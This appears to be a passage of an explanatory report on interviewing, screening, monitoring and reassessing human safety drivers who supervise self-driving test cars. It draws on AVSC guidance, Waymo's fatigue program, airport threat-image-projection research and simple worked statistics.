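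Interviewers should not require technical vocabulary, knowledge of the company's procedures, or statistics. A candidate who has never heard of a software update could get full marks by asking whether anything about the car is different today. Candidates also don't need to know that 200 trips without a dangerous failure rule out, at 95% confidence, only a dangerous failure rate above about one in 67 trips.

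The company also has to decide in advance how to combine the scores. A candidate with scores of 5, 5 and 1 has the same total as one with 4, 4 and 3. If the 1 is for the phone question, the first candidate expects the car to fail but would tolerate a driver who isn't watching it. A minimum score for each question would exclude that candidate, but a simple total would not. A real interview would need more than three questions, because one bad answer has too much influence on such a short test.

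### What companies and public bodies have disclosed

The most relevant company disclosure is from Argo AI, a developer of self-driving cars. In December 2021, it announced that the certification company TÜV SÜD had audited how Argo AI selected, trained and supervised its test drivers (Argo AI, 2021). TÜV SÜD compared Argo AI's procedures with AVSC's best practices and with J3018, SAE International's guidance on road testing, and concluded that Argo AI met the guidance and in some cases exceeded it.

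A summary from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC) mentions Argo AI's four-week training program for test specialists but gives no interview questions, scores or rejection rates. AVSC sets no pass mark for mindset, so an audit can confirm only that a company evaluates it.

AVSC's members promised to support the best practice, but that does not show how any of them interviews its drivers. Some developers also joined years after it was published, Waymo in January 2023 and Zoox and Torc Robotics later that year.

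Uber's selection criteria, which did not cover attitude, became public in detail because the NTSB investigated the Tempe crash.

Companies can also publish voluntary safety self-assessments. According to AVSC, NHTSA's guidance lets companies show their approach to safety "without needing to reveal proprietary intellectual property", so a self-assessment can describe a company's commitment to careful hiring without including its interview questions or scoring rules. AVSC advises states with concerns about test drivers to request a summary of the training provided, which need not cover selection.

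The British government has a code of practice for automated vehicle trials, which AVSC lists among its references, and the standards body BSI has a guide to safety operators, PAS 1884. Both advise organizations that run trials, so they show what officials and experts recommend, but not how any particular company chooses its drivers.

Companies have good reason to keep their questions secret, since candidates could prepare answers. But they could publish the dimensions they score, the number of independent interviewers, and the correlation between interview scores and drivers' later monitoring. Regulators could then judge the method without candidates finding it easier to pass.

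### Rehearsed answers

Fixed questions make interviews fairer but easier to prepare for. Levashina and colleagues note that websites list the questions particular companies ask, and that a small, predetermined set may leak more easily. Once candidates know that a good answer about the 201st trip mentions software changes and a braking point, the question mostly tests preparation. A company could rotate equivalent versions of the question, such as one about a new route after 50 clean trips and another about a familiar route at night after 300.

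An employer could tell all candidates what the interview measures. Levashina and colleagues describe four studies in which this raised ratings. One found better reliability and predictive validity, and another found that validity did not fall. But a different experiment found that people who could work out what interviewers were looking for got higher ratings, so disclosure might remove a useful difference between candidates. For test drivers, it seems reasonable to announce the topic of the equipment question, so that candidates have time to remember an incident, but keep the hypothetical situations secret.

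Candidates gain less from self-presentation in structured interviews, but they still gain something. In one meta-analysis, the correlation between verbal tactics, such as self-promotion, and interview ratings was 0.27 in interviews with little structure and 0.17 in highly structured ones. Candidates use such tactics less in interviews for promotion within a company, probably because the employer can check what they say. A company that recruits drivers from its own staff could make the same checks.

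### Demeanor and job-relatedness

Demeanor is the hardest quality to score fairly among those AVSC wants companies to evaluate. The word could refer to calmness under pressure, which matters when a car fails, but an interviewer mostly sees how someone behaves in a meeting. Although smiling and eye contact don't help a driver notice that a car is braking too late, the same meta-analysis found that such nonverbal tactics correlated with ratings at 0.40 in loosely structured interviews and still at 0.30 in highly structured ones.

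Huffcutt and Murphy raise a similar concern about fluent speakers, who can make ordinary experiences sound impressive. In their example, a skilled tax accountant seems distant in an interview and loses the job to a livelier but less capable candidate. Test drivers do need to communicate well, since AVSC expects crew members to speak clearly, concisely and without hesitation. But a short warning to a colleague takes less eloquence than a polished story, so interviewers should score whether they understood the answer, not how engaging it was.

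General impressions also leave more room for prejudice. A meta-analysis of 31 studies found that Black and Hispanic applicants received ratings about a quarter of a standard deviation lower than white applicants, with smaller gaps in highly structured interviews. When Levashina and colleagues pooled ten later studies of structured interviews, they found almost no difference by race, sex or disability, though they caution that ten is a small number of studies. Interviewers in the later studies were more likely to rate each answer separately, which may have reduced the differences.

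Asking every candidate the same questions may not be enough to prevent bias. Levashina and colleagues describe an experiment on bias against overweight applicants in which structuring only the questions reduced the bias, while structuring both the questions and the scoring eliminated it. A company that asks everyone the same questions but then gives an overall rating for demeanor would miss the added protection of structured scoring.

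The law is another reason to avoid such a rating. Under US federal employment law, if a hiring method excludes a disproportionate share of applicants of one race or sex, for example, the employer may have to show that the method is job-related and consistent with business necessity. A company could defend the phone question by citing its phone ban and crashes involving distracted drivers. It would struggle to defend rejecting someone for a poor demeanor unless it could identify the behavior and explain why the job required it, which a written job analysis would do.

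The simplest solution is to stop scoring demeanor separately and rate specific behavior instead. For example, interviewers could note whether a candidate describes their own part in a failure or only blames others.

### An expectation formed before the first trip

Even a fair interview with honest answers takes place before the candidate has seen the car succeed. The question about the 201st trip is meant to address this by having the candidate imagine 200 uneventful trips. But imagining them takes only a few seconds, and an expectation of failure wears down over the weeks spent supervising real trips.

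A candidate may therefore sincerely give the strong answer and later behave like the person who gave the weak one. People also tend to predict their own behavior from their intentions, and few applicants intend to stop paying attention.

A company could shorten the gap by having finalists supervise a faultless simulated drive before they answer. The crashes on the Swedish test track came after half an hour of faultless automation, so even a short drive might affect some candidates, but it would be a poor substitute for months of work. AVSC recommends periodically re-evaluating drivers' skills and their knowledge of the current system, but does not ask companies to repeat the mindset evaluation.

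## How much screening can reduce risk, and what has to follow hiring

Screening is worthwhile only if the drivers it selects miss fewer failures than those the company would otherwise have hired. Nobody has measured this difference for test drivers, but simple arithmetic shows roughly how large it could be.

### From validity to missed failures

Suppose that scores at selection and later monitoring both follow normal curves and have a correlation of r. If a company hires the better-scoring half of its applicants, the share of them who turn out to monitor better than the median applicant is:

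½ + arcsin(r) / π

The angle is in radians. As with the interview estimates, the gain is modest. The figure is 56% for a validity of 0.2 and 63% for 0.4. If a company hires only the top-scoring tenth of applicants, the figures rise to 64% and 77%, but it then needs ten applicants for every post.

A few very poor monitors may account for a large share of the missed failures, so these percentages don't show how many failures the drivers will miss. In a second hypothetical example, 200 of 1,000 applicants are weak monitors who would miss 40% of dangerous failures, and the other 800 would miss 10%. The company's screen rejects 60% of the weak monitors and 25% of the others.

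| | Weak monitors | Others | Average missed-failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 200 | 800 | 16% |
| Rejected | 120 | 200 | 21% |
| Hired | 80 | 600 | 13.5% |

The share of weak monitors falls from 20% to 12%, and the average missed-failure rate falls from 16% to 13.5%. If the car stays the same, about 15% fewer failures go uncorrected. But the company also turns away 200 people who would have monitored well, more than the weak monitors it catches. This is still a fairly good screen. Its results correlate at 0.30 with applicants' missed-failure rates, similar to the correlations researchers have found in the laboratory between monitoring and attention or memory.

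Even a perfect screen would leave an average miss rate of 10%, because the better monitors miss failures too. A measure that helps every driver isn't subject to that limit. If it cut everyone's misses by a fifth, the average would fall from 16% to 12.8% without any screening.

The benefit of screening can also disappear after hiring. If one in ten of the 600 better monitors becomes a weak one during the first year, the average rises to 16.2%, slightly worse than the original applicants' average. Months of supervising a reliable car could plausibly cause that decline.

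### Why a screen is hard to validate

Dangerous failures are too rare for a company to check whether drivers with good interview scores miss fewer of them. According to Waymo's simulations, its operators around Phoenix prevented a contact with another road user about once every 210,000 miles in 2019. At that rate, a driver who supervises 20,000 miles a year would face such an event about once a decade.

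The company also never sees how the applicants it rejected would have performed. If it finds that 12% of its drivers are weak monitors, it can't tell whether the screen reduced the share from 20% or the applicant pool already contained 12% and the screen did nothing. Hiring some applicants regardless of their scores would show whether the screen works, but if it does, this would put worse monitors in charge of prototypes on public roads. It would be safer to pay a random sample of rejected applicants to supervise a simulated car and compare them with the hired drivers on the same task.

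Dangerous misses are rare, so in practice a more frequent behavior has to be measured instead. Glances away from the road are the easiest to record. Gerling Konrad, Berrio and colleagues (2023), in *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation*, refined this measure by calculating what share of nearby vehicles and pedestrians the driver had faced. An infrared camera estimated which way the driver's head was facing, and the car's sensors located the vehicles and pedestrians.

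Seven people took turns simulating the safety driver's job over 25 laps of a route in Sydney. The software classified their attention at a busy junction as low on 10 laps and regular on 15. The researchers report that attention gradually fell as participants got used to the technology, but seven people are too few to establish this. Their method also divides any set of laps into a lower and a higher group, so "low" only means lower than on the other laps. Drivers can also face a hazard without responding to it, as some did on the Swedish test track.

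Responses to staged failures are closer to the job, but measuring one person takes many of them. The best evidence comes from airports that use threat image projection, in which a computer inserts a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners press a button when they suspect a threat, and the system immediately shows them whether it was fictional and records the response. Fictional threats appear in about 1% to 4% of bags. The principle is older than airport security, and Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, quote a 1964 discussion of it concerning radar monitors.

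In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analyzed about 1.2 million of these events from 728 screeners at a European airport. Detection rates reached a reliability of 0.7 after roughly 100 events per screener, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. For decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining, the researchers recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which took an average of 214 events to reach.

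The scores also predicted how well screeners found real objects. In nearly 1,200 covert tests, people working for the airport tried to smuggle prohibited items through the checkpoint, and screeners caught 79% of the items. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the fictional threats had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. For a screener with an average 79% chance of passing, that would mean a chance of about 85%.

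A company can't stage hundreds of failures for every driver. If test drivers differed from one another as much as screeners do, scores from ten staged failures would have a reliability of only about 0.19, so chance would mostly determine how drivers ranked. Measuring drivers as a group takes far fewer failures per driver. If 200 drivers face five staged failures each and miss 10% of the 1,000, their true average miss rate on that course is probably between 8% and 12%. The company can use that average to track whether supervision gets worse as the software improves, even though it reveals little about any one driver.

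Validating a screen also takes many drivers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a validity of 0.2, a company would need about 190 drivers, even if it could measure their monitoring perfectly. If the measure's reliability were 0.5, it would need about 390, more than the 254 operators Uber had in Tempe. Several companies could pool their data, but only if they used the same interview and the same measure of monitoring.

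### Breaks and working hours

Drivers will tire however well they scored in interviews, so the simplest measure is to give them breaks. AVSC considers a 15-minute break after every two hours of automated driving an appropriate baseline. Companies should adjust this for the complexity of the driving environment, the maturity of the system and how rested the driver is, and drivers should feel free to take extra breaks.

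AVSC also asks companies to cap working hours in any 24-hour period, but acknowledges that no definitive research exists on shift limits for test drivers. It refers companies to federal limits for other jobs, such as eight or nine hours of flying for pilots and 11 hours of driving for truckers carrying cargo. These limits are weak guides because steering a truck for 11 hours is different from watching one steer itself.

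Two hours is also long by the standards of other monitoring jobs. The European Union limits airport screeners to 20 continuous minutes of inspecting X-ray images, according to Buser, although little is known about how their performance changes over time. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss aviation security research center, cites a study in which screeners with a high workload became worse at detecting projected threats after ten minutes. For automated driving, *Predicting Driver Fatigue in Automated Driving with Explainability* (2021) cites earlier experiments that suggest drivers with nothing else to do will show signs of fatigue within 15 minutes. But Buser's experiment found no loss of sensitivity over an hour of screening, so the 20-minute limit may be stricter than necessary.

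Google's 2012–2013 trial, in which employees supervised cars on highways, also suggests that shorter sessions are safer. *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* (Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues, 2022) reports that 66% of sessions longer than 30 minutes contained incautious behavior, compared with 11% of sessions under 15 minutes. The difference appeared within two weeks of use.

Some of this difference is unavoidable, because a longer session leaves more time for at least one lapse. If the short sessions averaged ten minutes and the long ones an hour, a constant rate of lapses would produce incautious behavior in about 50% of the long sessions. The data therefore don't show how much attention worsened within a session.

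By the end of the trial, every participant had clearly been inattentive at some point, even though they had two hours of training and knew the company was monitoring them. These employees were not professional test drivers, and a single lapse does not make someone a weak monitor. Still, a company should not expect to find applicants who never lapse.

Changing tasks may help when a full break is impractical. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners usually moved to a different position at the checkpoint after about 20 minutes. Two test drivers could park and swap seats. This would relieve the driver of responsibility for the controls, but the person taking over would also have been watching the road.

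### Driver monitoring and Waymo's fatigue program

A driver's attention can fail between scheduled breaks. A driver monitoring system uses cameras or sensors to check whether the driver is watching the road, and AVSC recommends one for all road testing. Depending on the prototype, the system should sound a warning when drivers seem drowsy, look away, turn their heads or move their hands away from the wheel. If it can't give immediate warnings, the company should periodically review its recordings. AVSC also says companies should use mature monitoring technology and not test it on public roads at the same time as the car.

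Monitoring works best at catching drivers who look away from the road. Uber's operator in Tempe looked down so often that a monitoring alarm would probably have sounded many times before the crash, and a supervisor who saw the record could have stopped the trip.

Monitoring is less effective when people look but fail to notice. *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* reports essentially no evidence, across six experiments, that giving people feedback about where they had looked in a picture reduced misses or saved time. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, filming people in another experiment improved their detection overall but did not reduce the extra misses that occur when targets are rare. Cameras may therefore make test drivers more careful without making rare failures easier to notice.

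Waymo has published an unusually detailed program for keeping test drivers alert. In it, Favaro and colleagues describe 20 countermeasures that cover education, fatigue reporting, live monitoring, tasks during the drive and scheduling.

Drivers regularly rate their own sleepiness on a nine-point scale and should consider an extra break if they rate it 6 or more. Waymo advises employers not to use these ratings to judge performance, because drivers would then claim to be more alert than they are. A mindset questionnaire at hiring has the same problem, since the applicant's job depends on the answers.

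Cameras monitor drivers for long eye closures and other signs of drowsiness. When the software flags a driver, it alerts them and sends the video to several human raters. The raters aren't told whether the video was flagged or is part of a routine check, so the alarm can't influence their judgment. If they agree that the driver is very tired, a supervisor can recommend an extra break or, in more serious cases, ask for someone to collect the car and driver.

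The program also uses questions to keep drivers alert. If a driver hasn't interacted with the car for a while, the car may ask about current driving conditions, and the driver answers by pressing a button on the steering wheel. Drivers can ignore the question whenever safety requires it. After a missed answer the car may ask again, and support staff may call after a second miss. Favaro and colleagues say the questions recur because the benefit to alertness is short-lived. The questions may not help drivers catch hazards, however, since questions about the road didn't help participants do so in Mishler and Chen's experiment, although general knowledge questions did.

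Another measure is for drivers who switch off the automation by accident, such as by touching the accelerator. The car alerts the driver immediately. If the driver does nothing, the car alerts them again and may then notify support staff. This could have helped in the reported 2018 case of the Waymo driver who fell asleep.

Favaro and colleagues give no figures on how many failures drivers miss with and without the program. They say researchers still need to establish how well many of the methods work for people who monitor automation. The program mainly targets fatigue rather than deliberate rule-breaking, although raters can report a driver who is using a phone. Its precautions are well reasoned, but the size of their effect on risk is unknown.

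### Staged failures and the expectation they create

None of these measures gives drivers practice at handling a failure. AVSC recommends fault-injection training, in which instructors on a closed course put drivers in situations the automated system can't handle. Drivers also supervise a car whose system is degraded, so they learn to recognize the signs. Companies can use simulators for the most dangerous scenarios, and should repeat the exercises in refresher training because drivers rarely use these skills on the road. AVSC says companies should never run fault-injection evaluations on public roads.

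Staged failures might also counteract the tendency to miss rare events. In the first experiment of *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 102 students searched for a letter T among shapes resembling the letter L. A T appeared in 10% of the 250 ordinary pictures. When the researchers added 50 pictures that all contained a T and showed students afterward where it was, the students found more of the T's in the ordinary pictures, with no significant increase in false alarms. Later experiments suggested that the extra pictures helped by making targets seem more common, not by providing feedback.

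The extra targets also had to resemble the real ones to help. When students searched for both T's and O's, how much the added pictures helped them find each letter depended on how often that letter appeared in those pictures. This is a serious limit for a prototype, because its next failure may be one that no instructor has thought to stage. A company can at least stage a wide variety of failures and add each new kind that its cars produce.

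The number of extra targets would also be hard to match. The students saw 25 ordinary targets and 50 added ones, which tripled the total. If real failures come once a year, staging two for each real one is easy, but the total is then only three a year, which is still very rare. It matters more whether a burst of staged failures has a lasting effect. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which a short block with many targets and feedback made people more willing to report targets, and this persisted into later blocks where targets were rare and people received no feedback. But a test driver who returns to the road does get feedback, by repeatedly seeing the car succeed, so the effect may wear off sooner.

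Drivers may also learn that failures happen on the closed course and not on the road. Buser and colleagues warn of a similar problem at airports, where screeners who see only fictional threats projected into X-ray images may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no fictional threat. Frequent covert tests with real objects keep screeners expecting real threats. Test drivers can't be tested this way on the road, because a car that deliberately fails to brake endangers everyone around it.

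Even at airports, the method needs maintenance. In an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners rated about a third of the images as unrealistic. The detection rate for fictional threats rose over the four years, perhaps because screeners became familiar with the images, and the higher rate made it harder to tell good screeners from poor ones. By the last six months, it took 189 events to measure performance as reliably as 93 had at the start. A driver who has seen the same staged failures several times would likewise score well without necessarily being better prepared for new ones.

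### A second person in the car

Having a second person check can also reduce misses, without adding known targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a laboratory study, reports that inserting known targets did not improve sensitivity over having two people examine the images. A test car can also carry two people, but the second helps less if both tend to miss the same failures.

Suppose that each person would miss 10% of failures. If their misses were independent, both would miss only 1%. In general, the probability that both miss a failure is:

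m₁m₂ + ρ √[m₁(1 − m₁) m₂(1 − m₂)]

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two people's missed-failure rates, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. With a correlation of 0.3, both would miss 3.7% of failures, almost four times as many as if their misses were independent. The co-driver also has to warn the driver in time. If only half of the warnings come early enough, about 7% of failures go uncorrected.

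Two people in the same car are likely to miss the same failures. Both will find a pedestrian in dark clothing hard to see, and both have watched the car succeed on the same trips. Each may also rely on the other. Favaro and colleagues report that Waymo's drivers tended to assume all was well until their partner pointed out signs of fatigue. Drivers also took pride in not looking tired in front of a colleague, were reluctant to report someone they felt close to, and timed their extra breaks to suit their partner. The person in the passenger seat can't see the driver's face clearly, may be busy with other work, and gets tired too. Waymo therefore treats the second person as one safeguard among several.

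Laboratory evidence on pairs is mixed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites one study in which having two people search reduced the tendency to miss rare targets and another in which it did not. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes a more promising arrangement, in which people missed fewer rare targets when each looked for a different type. In a test car, the driver could watch the road while the co-driver follows the car's planned path on a screen. The co-driver might then notice that the car has no plan to stop for a pedestrian before its movement shows this, which would make the two people less likely to miss the same hazards.

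AVSC recommends at least two people in the car during early-stage testing, so that the driver can focus on safety while the crew monitors everything else. This makes sense for a prototype that fails often and produces many events to record. But AVSC wants vigilant drivers because they have to stay alert for longer as failures become rarer. By that reasoning, a second person is at least as useful later, when there is less to record but more need for someone to notice a distracted or sleepy driver. AVSC says driver monitoring may become more important as the technology matures, but it doesn't apply the same reasoning to crew size.

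AVSC's definition of "early-stage" adds to the problem because it gives a company little help in deciding when one person is enough. The definition comes from a US defense procurement guide and refers to demonstrating a prototype in an operational environment, which could describe nearly all testing on public roads.

Favaro and colleagues criticize a related idea in industry guidance, that drivers of late-stage prototypes may need less specialized training. They caution that a more capable car leaves its driver with less to do, which increases the risk of fatigue and complacency. Yet Waymo's program lets qualified drivers work alone for certain software releases. This is defensible if the company has shown that other safeguards compensate for the lack of a second person, but not simply because the car rarely fails. Koopman and Osyk's model implies that supervision should become more rigorous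 in the middle of a program, when a company may be tempted to save money by removing the second person.

### Repeating the assessment

AVSC's periodic re-evaluations of drivers' knowledge and skills could also cover their expectations of the car. After 200 uneventful trips, a driver can answer from experience both the interview question about the 201st and a questionnaire about trust in that particular system.

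Experienced drivers know the right answers to the first interview's questions, so a second interview should do more than repeat them. The interviewer could ask where on a recent trip the driver last considered taking over, and why they did or didn't. The company can then compare the answer with the recording, which it could not do with an applicant. Random samples of video and results from staged failures would be even harder to fake.

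In the example of 1,000 applicants, suppose the company reassesses its 680 hires with a method that is as accurate as the original screen and whose errors are unrelated to the screen's. The reassessment would flag 48 of the 80 weak monitors and 150 of the 600 others. Moving all of them to other work would reduce the average missed-failure rate from 13.5% to 12%. Reassessment can also find people who monitored well at first and became weak later, which no hiring test can do.

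Three-quarters of the drivers the assessment flags would be good monitors, so dismissing them all would be wasteful and unfair. A milder response, such as a day of staged failures, shorter spells at the wheel or a second person in the car, would do less harm when the assessment is wrong. It would also give drivers less reason to hide that they have come to trust the car. Waymo's program takes a similar approach to fatigue by letting employers move tired drivers to useful work off the road. Deliberate phone use is different because the driver knows it breaks the rules.

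Drivers probably need reassessment most after a long run without failures and before they start working alone. Another good time is after a major software update, which can introduce new faults. If the company keeps the original interview scores, it can check whether they predict how drivers perform a year later, and change or drop the interview if they don't.
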